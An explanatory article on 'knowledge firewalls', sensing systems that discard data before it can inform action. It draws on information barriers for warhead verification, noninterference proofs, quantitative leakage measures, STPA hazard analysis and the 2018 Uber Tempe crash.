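# Knowledge firewalls: AI systems built to discard what they sense before it can inform action

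## What a knowledge firewall is and why one would be built

A knowledge firewall is a design that stops a machine with sensors from keeping information about its surroundings or passing it to the parts of the machine that can act, except for one small signal that the designers declare in advance. For example, a sensor in a corridor might measure the heat in front of it many times a second, send the door controller only a yes or no on whether someone is there, and discard the rest of the data.

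"Knowledge firewall" is a descriptive label, not a settled term, for a requirement that two fields partly share. The engineering it needs exists under other names. Arms-control specialists build "information barriers", and people who work on small embedded devices build "machine learning sensors". Similar names mean other things. FINOS's *AI Firewall Implementation and Management* uses "AI firewall" for a security system that inspects and filters the traffic to and from AI models. *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, uses the heading "The Zero-Knowledge Firewall" for an argument about whether courts should have access to people's chats with AI services.

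### The loop that the firewall interrupts

Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, divide an autonomous system into perception and action. Perception builds and updates a model of the machine's surroundings, and action uses that model to make a plan and carry it out. In a self-driving car, the model is something like an annotated map showing local roads and junctions, traffic signals, and each nearby object's position, size, velocity and inferred intent. Camera images go to an object detector and, in parallel, to a localizer that works out where the car is. A tracker then links each object to its past movements and predicts its path, and a fusion stage puts everything into one set of coordinates. The planner uses only the resulting model, not the images.

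Such a model has to accumulate observations over time, because no tracker can predict a cyclist's path from one frame. Modules also share the model. In an example from *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), a car's perception module detects a red light, estimates the distance to it and writes both into a "World state" for a separate module to use. Any other module with access to the store can then use that information too, including for purposes nobody had in mind when they fitted the camera. A knowledge firewall targets both the accumulation and the sharing.

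Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, hold that every machine that responds to its surroundings needs a model of them, although in a simple controller the model is present only indirectly, as control laws that engineers worked out at design time. Rodney Brooks's robots are the usual counterexample. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes them as layers of simple reflex units, each connecting a sensor to a response. The units pass signals along wires but cannot share states, and nothing in the machine models the world for planning or search.

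Much of this disagreement is over the word "model", and a firewall's designer can mostly avoid it by asking about representations instead. A representation here is any internal state that depends on what the sensors picked up, whether or not a person could read it. A control law fixed at the factory doesn't count, but a single flag that flips when the radar echo gets strong does, as do the numbers in the middle layers of a neural network while it processes an image.

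### No persistence and no reach

Call the components that receive or process raw sensor data the sensing side. The acting side is whatever can move something, send something or change a setting, together with everything that feeds it. A knowledge firewall has to meet two conditions:

- **No persistence.** No representation outlives a stated limit, the retention window.
- **No reach.** Nothing that depends on the sensor data gets to the acting side except through the gate, which is one declared channel with a fixed message format and a fixed rate.

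Both need to be stated more precisely before anyone can test them, but they are already clear enough to tell apart. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) provides an example of each by requiring new vehicles to carry a driver distraction warning and an event data recorder.

According to the French government site Service Public, the distraction warning uses a camera behind the steering wheel and sounds an alert when the driver stops paying attention. Every new passenger car and van in the EU has needed one since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The regulation forbids the system to retain more data than it needs and requires it to delete the data immediately after processing. An annex from the Council of the European Union adds that the system may use camera data but may not identify the person. Very little data is therefore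 kept, but it still triggers an alarm, and the duty to delete it does not limit what it may trigger before it is deleted.

The event data recorder is the reverse. It stores speed, braking, the tilt of the vehicle and the state of its safety systems for the moments around a collision, and the driver cannot switch it off. Under the regulation, national authorities can obtain the data only for accident research and analysis. Here the data persists by design, and the record steers nothing. (Much the same readings get to the brakes by other routes, so the car as a whole meets neither condition. It is the recorder, taken alone, that has no reach.)

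One existing device comes close to meeting both, although it does not drive a car or open a door. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes an information barrier that checks whether a sealed container holds the radioactive material its owner declared. A germanium detector records gamma-ray energies, and software compares them with those expected from the declared material. A green light comes on if the material is there, and a red one if it is absent or there is too little of it. No other information leaves the electronic unit, which deletes everything it collected as soon as it has shown the result. Norway and the United Kingdom each built a prototype, and in June 2009 they used both in an exercise on a mock weapon containing cobalt-60.

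### Safeguards that resemble it

Engineers often protect people from an autonomous system by adding a monitor, conventional software that checks each proposed action and overrides the unsafe ones. A monitor needs knowledge to do this. Jha and colleagues distinguish an independent monitor, which has its own sensing and perhaps a very crude model, from an integrated one, which predicts several steps ahead and needs a model much closer to the main system's. In their example of a crude monitor failing, the main system gives a cyclist a wide berth, and a lane-keeping monitor steers the car back toward the cyclist. More information would have helped the monitor avoid this mistake. A monitor that can override actions is part of the acting side, so a firewall cuts it off along with everything else there. A builder who wants both has to fit the information the monitor needs through the gate.

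The distraction warning's safeguard is to delete data after using it, which is too late to limit how the system acts on that data. Brooks's robots are an extreme example, since they keep almost nothing but still respond to whatever they sense.

Access control is harder to distinguish from a firewall, because the two have the same effect when access control works. It determines who may read data that exists. *Machine Learning Sensors* (Warden, Stewart and colleagues, 2022) explains why that is weak protection in small devices. The machine-learning model usually runs inside the same software as everything else, so the raw images sit in memory that other code can read, and embedded operating systems usually do not or cannot easily restrict that access. To be sure that nobody can turn the camera into a spying device, an auditor has to check all of the software, including third-party network code,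 and the next update may invalidate the audit. A firewall keeps the images out of that memory, so a changed permission cannot expose them.

The word "knowledge" may also lead readers to confuse firewalls with attempts to remove dangerous subjects from an AI model's trained weights, the numbers that store what it learned. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes one such method, GRAM, developed by the research group AE Studio with Anthropic. GRAM adds a separate group of neurons to a language model for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, only the virology group learns from it, and developers can later delete that group. With four subjects, one training run gave a model with 16 possible configurations, and deleting a group removed the capability about as well as never training on the material. These results are preliminary. The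 largest model had 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models. GRAM only affects what a model learns in training, so a model without its virology group still takes in everything a camera feeds it. A firewalled model could know a great deal about virology but receive no information on whether the lights in the room are on.

### Why someone would want one

One reason to build a knowledge firewall is to limit what a faulty or hijacked machine can do. *Robots as AI Double Agents* (2023) warns that "a robot that avoids you is also tracking you". Its example is a robot arm with an attached sensor, which can gather data about coworkers during ordinary work because the motion planner also determines where the sensor points. An intruder who takes over a controller behind a firewall can use its motors but cannot learn from it where any particular person is.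 This protection is narrow. A door controller that receives only one bit, indicating whether someone is there, can still slam the door on whoever is present, but it cannot target a particular person.

Privacy is the more familiar reason to build a knowledge firewall. In *Worse is Better for Ambient Sensing*, Reynolds and Wren (2006) compared the ethics of camera networks and networks of infrared motion detectors, and their title suggests they preferred the motion detectors. Warden and colleagues point out that whether a person is present is usually not sensitive information, but the raw camera feed used to determine it could do a lot of damage if the wrong people obtained it. *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (2023) gives examples of existing person detectors that process images on the sensor and send out only a summary.

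Secrecy between states resembles privacy between people, but the parties trust each other much less. An inspector wants to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine before its owner dismantles it, and the owner does not want to reveal how it works. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that the owner must be confident that the equipment does not "store or transmit" sensitive information, terms close to persistence and reach. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with no digital electronics in its measurement path. The circuit has about 500 large, ordinary components. It shorts detector pulses to ground unless they arrive in agreed windows of time, and the inspector sees only the counts from two such windows. Only 15 of the components carry the raw pulses.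 This small number matters because, as the paper concedes, an information barrier moves the burden of proof from the warhead to the barrier, which someone then has to check.

The last and least respectable reason is to avoid receiving information that would trigger a legal duty. Under section 93 of the United Kingdom's *Merchant Shipping Act 1995*, as it stood in 1998, a ship's master who receives "information from any source" that a ship or aircraft is in distress must normally go to help with all speed. *(No) Help in Sight*, a paper on uncrewed ships, traces the duty to assist through more than a century of conventions. An uncrewed ship with good cameras would often receive such information, unless it could use its sensors to steer around a lifeboat but not to identify it as one. For AI chat logs, Loeb & Loeb recommend the milder step of never creating a link between users' identities and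 their prompts, so that no court can order its disclosure. Whether discarding data can also remove a duty to respond is a legal question that engineering cannot settle.

These four purposes call for different designs, so a builder who asks for a knowledge firewall needs to say which purpose it serves. If the aim is to limit damage, a sealed recorder whose data cannot reach the motors does no harm and can help investigators after an accident. If the aim is privacy, that same recorder may be what people object to. If the aim is secrecy, the output can be kept forever, since an inspector will write down "green" anyway, but both sides must be able to take the hardware apart. For an operator trying to avoid legal knowledge, even one bit of output may be too much, because "someone is here" could be the fact that creates a legal duty. The purposes can also conflict within a single product. The Next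 Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* reports that safety researchers welcomed the cabin camera while privacy advocates were wary of it.

### The gate, and a corridor

A firewall that blocks everything a sensor detects makes the sensor useless, so any design worth building lets a little information through. The door, car or inspector needs a minimum amount to do its job, and the purpose of the firewall sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no firewall will work, and the builder has to give up either the task or the protection.

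Ordinary engineering practice also pushes toward a wider gate. *Physical AI* (2026) lists as a design requirement that data passed between perception, planning and control include its uncertainty and validity as well as the nominal value. A one-bit message has no room for that extra information. There are good reasons for the requirement, including fatal accidents.

The corridor sensor is an eight-by-eight array of heat-sensing pixels. It records 12 bits per pixel at ten frames a second, or 7,680 bits a second. A small processor beside the array decides whether any of the warm patches is a person. Every five seconds it sends the door controller one bit, 1 if someone is there and 0 if nobody is, while the array produces 38,400 bits in the same time. This ratio somewhat overstates how much information is discarded, because neighbouring pixels and successive frames mostly repeat each other.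 The array and its processor are the sensing side. The door controller, the motor and anything else connected to them are the acting side. The gate is the wire between the two sides, together with the rule that it carries one bit every five seconds.

The closest published design is the person detector that Warden and colleagues propose for jobs such as controlling lights, heating and doors. It contains a small camera and has three pins, for power, ground and a signal that stays high while people are present. Its gate differs from the corridor sensor's mainly in timing. The detector's signal can change whenever the model next runs, so it shows fairly precisely when a person came and left. The corridor sensor sends its bit on a fixed schedule, so it shows those times only to within five seconds.

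With one bit sent every five seconds, the controller may be acting on information that is nearly five seconds old, and a person can walk into a doorway in that time. The bits also add up to 17,280 a day, and a controller that stores them has a record of activity in the corridor. If only one person ever works late on that floor, the night entries are about her. The retention window therefore has to cover the bits that have passed the gate as well as the frames behind it.

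The sensing side also has a memory problem. To tell a person standing still from a radiator, the processor will probably need a running average of how the empty corridor looks. That average is a representation because it depends on sensor data, and it has to last much longer than any single frame to be useful.

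## Stating the requirement so that it can be tested

A tester can check that nothing reaches the acting side except through the gate by changing what the sensors pick up and seeing whether anything changes on the acting side. This is better than tracing the wires, because information can also travel through shared memory, a shared power supply or the timing of events, and a wiring diagram may show none of these.

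### Comparing two runs

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) turned this idea into a property they named noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. The "users" can be software processes as well as people. The property holds if, for every possible sequence of commands, the second group sees the same output when the machine is run again from the start with the first group's commands deleted.

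Deleting commands is awkward for a sensor. A heat array delivers ten frames a second whether or not anything is happening, and a missing frame would itself be noticeable. It is easier to replace the data. Let s and s′ be two streams of sensor data, let c be everything else that goes into the machine (settings, clock, button presses), and let A(s, c) be everything that then happens on the acting side, including changes in its memory. Noninterference becomes:

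A(s, c) = A(s′, c) for all s, s′ and c

A machine that passes the deletion test also passes this one. Deleting the sensor data from either run leaves the same sequence. Both runs must match that sequence, so they must also match each other.

The requirement is hard to test in practice because it must hold for all pairs. A single frame from the corridor sensor can take 2^768 different values, so nobody can try every pair. An auditor who tests selected pairs can find a violation but cannot rule one out.

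A proof can cover every run. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives a version of the unwinding theorem, which replaces the condition on whole runs with conditions on single steps. The designer first decides which parts of the machine's state a component can see. Two states look alike to the component if those parts match. States that look alike must produce the same output for the component, and must still look alike after any single action is applied to both. An action by something that is not allowed to influence the component must leave the component's view unchanged. If every step meets these conditions, noninterference holds for runs of any length.

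Rushby also explains why a list of permissions is a weaker specification. The best-known access-control model of the time, by Bell and La Padula, restricts who may read and alter the objects it lists, but it doesn't list the tables that store the permissions. As a result, two of the model's published rules let information leak. Noninterference avoids this problem because it specifies what an observer can see, not the mechanism that controls what they see.

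The test depends on a complete account of what the observer can see. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function covers everything users receive from the system, and they leave aside whatever users find out by other means. If A(s, c) omits the timing of messages or the power supply's voltage, a machine can pass the test while leaking information through either one. Security engineers call such a path a covert channel because it carries information although nobody designed it to. Goguen and Meseguer also exclude what someone could infer by combining permitted outputs, which matters a great deal for a sensor that sends a permitted bit every five seconds.

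### Making room for the gate

The corridor sensor fails plain noninterference when someone walks in, because the bit changes and the door opens. Rushby describes the same difficulty in a device that encrypts network messages. Plain text arrives on the "red" side, which sends the body of each message through an encryption unit and the address around it through a bypass. The "black" side then puts the two together and sends them out. Forbidding red to influence black is too strict, since everything black sends originally came from red, but simply allowing that influence would let red send plain text to black without encrypting it.

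Goguen and Meseguer proposed a way to specify such channels in 1982, but Rushby reports that it was incorrect and that they later recognised this. He credits the first satisfactory treatment to Haigh and Young, who changed which actions the tester deletes. The tester now keeps an action on the red side if the encryption unit or the bypass acts after it, because either could legitimately have passed the information on, and deletes all other red actions.

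In the corridor, the tester keeps every frame up to the latest gate message and deletes the later ones. The door controller must behave as it would if no frames had been deleted. If someone walks in two seconds after a message, nothing on the acting side may change for another three seconds.

This version does not restrict what the gate may send. Rushby notes that specifying what the intermediate components must do is a separate problem, and a gate that copied every frame to the door controller would meet the requirement. Critics have also argued that Haigh and Young's definition still allows some flows it was meant to exclude. A firewall therefore also needs a requirement on the content of the messages. Declassification is security researchers' term for the deliberate release of protected information, and specifying it for a gate takes two conditions. Let g(s) be the messages that the gate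 sends when the sensors receive s, and let p(s) be the declared fact, which here is whether someone was present at each five-second mark.

- If g(s) = g(s′), then A(s, c) = A(s′, c).
- If p(s) = p(s′), then g(s) = g(s′).

The first condition means sensor data affects the acting side only through the messages. The second means the messages depend only on the declared fact. If a dishonest supplier programs the processor to report tall people and ignore short ones, the door controller still receives only its one bit, so the first condition holds. But the bit now depends on height, so the second condition fails.

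Even detectors built in good faith break the second condition. A heat sensor will sometimes miss a person in a thick coat, so the bit depends partly on the coat. A builder can require the first condition to hold exactly, but can only require that violations of the second stay small, so the builder needs a way to measure them.

### What counts as keeping something

Two runs can also serve to define persistence. Let W be the retention window and let M(t) be the complete state of the machine at time t. Suppose that two runs have the same sensor data for the last W seconds, and the same settings and other inputs throughout, but different sensor data before that. The condition is:

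If s and s′ agree from t − W to t, then M(t) is the same in both runs.

"Complete" has to include log files, leftover data in working memory, the bits the door controller stores, and the weights of any neural network that keeps learning after installation.

The corridor sensor's running average of the empty corridor fails the test for every finite W because, apart from rounding, it never entirely loses a reading. Suppose the weight of an old reading halves every ten minutes. If someone stands still for ten minutes and raises one pixel by 200 units, on a scale of 4,096, the average for that pixel rises by 100 units. An hour after the person leaves, it is still about 1.6 units too high.

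The designer could instead average over a half-hour block, use the result during the next half hour, and then delete it. The average would never depend on data more than an hour old. An hour is a long retention window for a device that discards its frames in a tenth of a second, but an auditor can at least check it.

### Memory in the surroundings

A machine can pass this test and still use information about the past if it leaves traces in its surroundings and senses them later. A robot vacuum cleaner with no memory could avoid ground it has covered by checking whether the carpet is clean. The slime mould *Physarum*, a single large cell, may also avoid places it has already explored by using its secretions as a cue, according to *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*.

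Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, have used this effect deliberately. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes an agent that chooses each action from its current observation alone. That observation includes a few added memory bits, which the agent can change through its actions. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy makes the whole system behave optimally even when it can observe only part of its world. Coordination through such traces is usually called stigmergy.

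*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) studies agents that have no special memory bits, only ordinary objects that they perceive through their usual senses. It argues that reaching a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, so if an agent reaches it with less internal memory, its environment must supply the rest. The traces in the environment that serve as memory could also come from another agent's behaviour. Two firewalled machines in one building might therefore provide memory for each other, although neither stores anything.

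Suppose the corridor door stays open for a few minutes after someone goes through, letting in warm air from the next room. The latest frames then contain evidence of a person who has left, although no component had to store it. The persistence test misses this because the tester makes the recent sensor data, including the effect of the warm air, the same in both runs.

To find it, the tester has to run the machine once with a visitor in the corridor and once without. After the visitor has been gone for longer than W, the tester compares the machine's state in the two runs, then repeats the experiment with the door motor disconnected. A difference that appears only with the motor connected comes from a trace the machine left. A difference that appears either way probably comes from a trace the visitor left, such as a bench warmed by sitting, which no change to the machine's design can prevent.

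### Measuring what gets through

*Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, uses a password checker to show why we need to measure how much information flows. A checker cannot satisfy noninterference, because every rejected guess rules out one password, but few people would call it broken for that. A limit of k bits is a compromise between forbidding all flow and allowing any amount.

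The usual starting point is entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is the average uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025) describe a program that copies the last five bits of a random 32-bit number into its output. The program leaks 5 bits and leaves 27 unknown. For the corridor, suppose that someone is present in 5% of the five-second intervals and that the detector makes no mistakes. Each message then carries about 0.29 bits on average, rather than a full bit, because most messages are a predictable 0.

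The data processing inequality makes such figures useful for a firewall. If Z depends on X only through Y, then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Later processing cannot add information about the source. Xie, in lecture notes for a Duke University course, states the same result for any statistic computed from data. No software on the acting side can recover the heat image from the presence bits. The inequality assumes that the acting side has no other source of information about the corridor. With a staff rota, for example, a single 1 at midnight might identify a person. Even then, each one-bit message adds at most one bit to what the rota reveals.

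Mutual information is an average, so it can hide a serious leak. Smith showed this in a 2009 paper that the Aarhus University slides reproduce in part. His example compares two programs, each given here a random 64-bit secret. The first outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by eight and otherwise outputs 1. The second always outputs the secret's last nine bits. The first program therefore reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while someone who sees the second program's output has only one chance in 2^55 of guessing the rest. Yet the first looks slightly safer when measured by mutual information, because it leaks about 8.2 bits and the second leaks 9.

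Smith's alternative starts from vulnerability, the chance that an attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try. Before the attacker sees any output, it is V(X) = max P(x). Afterwards it is V(X | Y) = Σ P(y) max P(x | y), the chance of a correct guess averaged over the possible outputs. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio:

L = log₂ [V(X | Y) / V(X)]

By this measure the first program leaks about 61 bits and the second still leaks 9, which matches the danger much better.

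The number of bits leaked is less informative about how much harm a leak does. If the attacker's chance of guessing the secret rises from one in a million to two in a million, one bit has leaked, the same as if it rises from a half to certainty. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) also gives an additive measure, V(X | Y) − V(X), which separates these cases. Attackers may also want something other than the exact secret. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) covers this with g-leakage, which scores guesses by how much the attacker gains from them, so a partly correct guess can count.

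*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) argues for assuming as little as possible about the attacker, because a guarantee can fail if its assumptions are wrong. Its measure, maximal leakage, is stricter than mutual information. The paper also shows that leakage can exceed a channel's Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry messages reliably. This is possible because an attacker can benefit from better odds of guessing correctly, even without receiving reliable messages.

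If a gate has n possible outputs, its mutual information, min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage are each at most log₂ n bits. The designer can therefore bound the leakage without choosing between the three measures, as long as the possible outputs are counted correctly. For min-entropy leakage, the limit holds because V(X | Y) is a sum with one term for each output, and no term can be larger than V(X), so the total is at most n times V(X). A one-bit message can thus at most double an attacker's chance of guessing right.

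### The corridor sensor in bits

The heat array produces about 664 million bits a day, and the gate passes 17,280. There are 2^17,280 possible sequences of messages in a day, so the gate can leak at most 17,280 bits a day.

The gate removes more than 99.99% of the raw data, but the remaining record of activity has no gaps, and a year of it fits in less than 800 kilobytes. At 5% occupancy, the daily record contains fewer than 5,000 bits of information. The true figure is even lower, because someone who is there now will probably still be there in five seconds. This shouldn't reassure anyone, since the figure measures how far the record can be compressed without losing any of it.

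A small change to the gate can raise the limit considerably. If the processor may skip a message, silence becomes a third possible output, so each interval can carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the daily limit rises to about 27,400 bits. If the processor cannot skip messages but can delay each one by any of 1,000 distinguishable amounts, there are 2,000 possibilities per interval and the limit is about 189,000 bits a day. Because the wire still carries only ones and zeros in both cases, the gate's declaration has to fix the rate and timing of messages as well as their format.

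If the door controller overwrites each bit from the gate with the next, it never holds more than one at a time, but a connected device could still copy the bits as they arrive.

### When three tests of "no representation" disagree

A builder who claims that a machine contains no representation of the corridor could mean at least three things:

- **Independence.** The machine's state and the events in the corridor are statistically independent, so their mutual information is zero.
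- **Probe failure.** A probe, which is a model trained to recover a fact from the machine's internal state, does no better than guessing.
- **No effect on behaviour.** Changing the sensor data changes nothing that the machine does.

Four made-up devices show how far these can come apart.

| Device | Independence | Probe failure | No effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores plain frames that nothing reads | Fails | Fails | Passes |
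| Stores encrypted frames and deletes the key | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Splits the presence bit between two memory cells | Fails | Passes with a weak probe | Fails |
| Has a clock and no sensor | Fails | Fails | Passes |

A minute of the encrypted frames is 460,800 bits, and encryption keys are commonly 128 bits long. Only 2^128 of the 2^460,800 possible recordings could therefore have produced the stored data. This means the stored data has high mutual information with what happened in the corridor, but no practical probe would find any of it.

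*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses intercepted encrypted messages to make this point. It proposes measuring only the information that an observer with limited computing power can use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates the formula:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here V is the set of models available to the observer, X is the data they have, and Y is what they want to predict. H_V is the uncertainty that remains when they use the best model in the set. Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, because processing such as decryption can increase it. A failed probe is therefore evidence only about what today's probes can extract. If a copy of the key turns up next year, someone could use it to recover the recording of the corridor from the same stored data.

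The split presence bit is a more serious problem for the probe test, because the information controls the door. The processor tosses a fair coin and stores the result in one cell. It stores the same result in the other cell if the corridor is empty, and the opposite result if someone is there. Each cell alone is random. A probe that can only add up the cells' values with fixed weights cannot distinguish the two situations, but the controller can compare the cells and open the door when they differ. A more flexible probe would find the bit easily.

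The clock shows the opposite mistake. Suppose it opens the door at nine on weekdays, when people arrive. Its state correlates with whether someone is in the corridor, so it fails the independence test, and a probe could predict presence from it fairly well. But it has never received anything from the corridor. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* distinguishes information sharing, which correlation is enough to produce, from information flow, which needs a cause and is what a firewall restricts.

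Comparing the machine's complete state in two runs gives a better answer for all four devices. Changing the sensor data alters the plain frames, the encrypted frames and the split bit, but not the clock. The comparison gives a false positive in one unusual case. If the machine scrambles each frame with a random key of the same length and then destroys the key, the remaining noise reveals nothing about the frame, but two runs with the same key and different sensor data still leave different noise.

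The corridor sensor's half-hour average fails all three tests. It depends on who was there, a probe could use it to detect someone who stood still for most of the half hour, and it affects the door. During the next half hour, the processor treats that person's warmth as part of the empty corridor, so it may send a 0 while she is still standing there, and the door may close on her.

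## Deciding what must still reach the controls

The corridor door can hit someone even when the sensor has detected her correctly, if the message reaches the controls too late or leaves out a fact they need. A builder deciding what the gate should let through has to start from the harm the door can do and work back to the information that would prevent it.

### Working back from each harm

Safety engineers already have a method for making most of this decision, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes its four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards they want to avoid, draw a diagram of what controls what, list the commands that could be unsafe, and work out how each unsafe command could come about. A command can be unsafe because the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or ends it too soon.

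*Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* applies the method to a train door. The controller's picture of its surroundings, which STPA calls its process model, has two variables, whether the train is moving and whether it is at a platform. For each combination, the analysts ask whether opening the door would be hazardous, and whether it could still be hazardous if the command came early or late. They then ask whether failing to open it would be hazardous. For a firewall, the variables that change the answers are the candidates to pass through the gate. The train's exact speed and the number of passengers don't change them, so they can stay on the sensing side.

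The list usually shrinks further, because two situations need different messages only if no single action is safe in both. Let S(x) be the set of actions that are safe in situation x. One message can cover a whole group of situations G if at least one action is safe in all of them:

⋂ S(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all x in G

If n is the smallest number of such groups that covers every situation, the gate needs n different messages, or log₂ n bits per message. The table for the corridor, which has a sliding door, is short.

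| Harm | Information that would prevent it | Latest useful moment |
|---|---|---|
| The door closes on someone | Whether anyone is in or near the doorway | Before the door reaches her, with time left to stop |
| The door stays shut and someone cannot get out | Whether anyone is waiting | A few seconds after she arrives |
| The door stands open for hours and lets heat out | Whether the corridor is empty | Several minutes after it empties |

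If the builder listed only the first harm, the gate would need no messages, because a door that never closes cannot trap anyone. The presence bit is necessary because leaving the door open raises the heat bill. This is why analysts using STPA consider commands that the controller fails to give as well as those it gives.

Grouping also lets a one-bit message account for some of the uncertainty that *Physical AI* says perception data should carry. The sensor can send a 1 both when someone is there and when its reading is unclear, because an open door is the safer choice in both cases. However, nobody looking at the door controller can then distinguish a broken sensor from a busy corridor.

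The analysis has to cover accidents in which every part works. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares how industry standards define a hazard. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, limits the term to harm from malfunctioning behaviour. By that definition, a door that closes on someone because the next message isn't due yet is working as designed and presents no hazard. ISO 21448 also counts harm from incomplete specifications and technical limits, which would include harm from a gate that is too narrow. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson) likewise holds that accidents can come from interactions between components even when none has failed. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2017) includes missing feedback, delayed feedback and an incomplete process model among the causes of unsafe commands. A firewall introduces all three on purpose, so its builder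 has to show that none leads to a harm on the list.

### A three-second door and a five-second message

Suppose the door takes three seconds to close and starts as soon as a 0 arrives. If someone walks into the doorway just after that message, the controller has no information about her for another five seconds. The door closes fully or hits her at least two seconds before the next message.

Let T be the time between messages, d the time it takes to detect a person and send the message, and b the time the door takes to stop. Let τ be the time between the person's appearance and the moment the door would reach her. The gate is fast enough if:

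T + d + b < τ

If a door closes in three seconds, τ is at most three seconds for someone who appears as it starts to move, so a T of five seconds fails whatever the other values are.

Sending ten bits a second cuts T to 0.1 seconds. If detection takes 0.2 seconds and stopping takes 0.3, the longest delay falls from 5.5 seconds to 0.6, and the door travels 18 cm in that time instead of closing completely. Sending bits faster would not help, because the heat array records only ten frames a second.

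Reporting every tenth of a second raises the total to 864,000 bits a day, fifty times the original 17,280. Actual leakage increases by much less, and the new information is mostly about timing. The record of one visit at five-second intervals usually won't distinguish someone who takes four seconds to cross the corridor from someone who takes six. The difference is obvious at tenth-of-a-second intervals, and walking speed may be enough to tell two colleagues apart.

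The builder could meet the deadline with fewer bits. The sensor could send fast messages only while the door is closing. At 200 closings a day and 30 messages per closing, that adds 6,000 bits, for a daily total of about 23,300. A hijacked controller could open and close the door all day to get more bits, so the sensing side would have to enforce the limit itself, and the door would have to stay open once the allowance ran out. The builder could instead keep the five-second messages and slow the door down. To leave a 50 cm gap after the longest delay, the door would have to take about twelve seconds to close, and people would probably prop it open.

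A contact strip along the edge of the door avoids the trade-off between delay and leakage. When the strip touches something, a switch cuts power to the motor, so the door stops without any message passing through the gate or anyone having to locate the person.

### Lost history in Tempe

Two road accidents show what can happen when a controller acts without information its sensors had already picked up. Neither car had a knowledge firewall, so the accidents are evidence of how acting without that information can cause harm, but they can't be used to estimate how often a firewall would do so.

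On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the impact using the car's recordings, most of which a firewalled car would have discarded.

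Uber's software sorted the objects it detected into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It then predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. A vehicle's usual goal, for example, was to continue along its lane. When the software changed an object's class, it stopped using its earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

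| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
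| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do out of concern that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. By then, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make one less severe, so it sounded an alert and began a plan for a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit her.

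Uber's braking limits allow a rough estimate of when the car had to start braking to stop in time. Uber capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could build up at 5 m/s³. Under both limits, a car travelling at 44.7 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The sensors had detected her 3.5 seconds before that deadline, but the software did not predict that she would be in the car's way until 0.9 seconds after it. Slowing down without stopping might also have saved her by giving her time to get across.

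It is hard to say how much of this was due to the lost history. The "bicycle" label held for about a second, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and the software still predicted that she would travel along the next lane, because it assigned that goal to bicycles there. Uber also had not designed the software to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. After the crash, Uber changed it to keep an object's earlier positions when the class changes, to allow for such crossings, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. The simulation tested the changes together, so it cannot show what effect keeping the history had. NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

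The accident supports a narrower conclusion, that continuous detection is not enough if the software keeps losing the connection between one detection and the next. A sensor that measures only position needs at least two sightings of an object to give its speed and direction, so designing a system with too short a retention window would have the same effect as Uber's resets.

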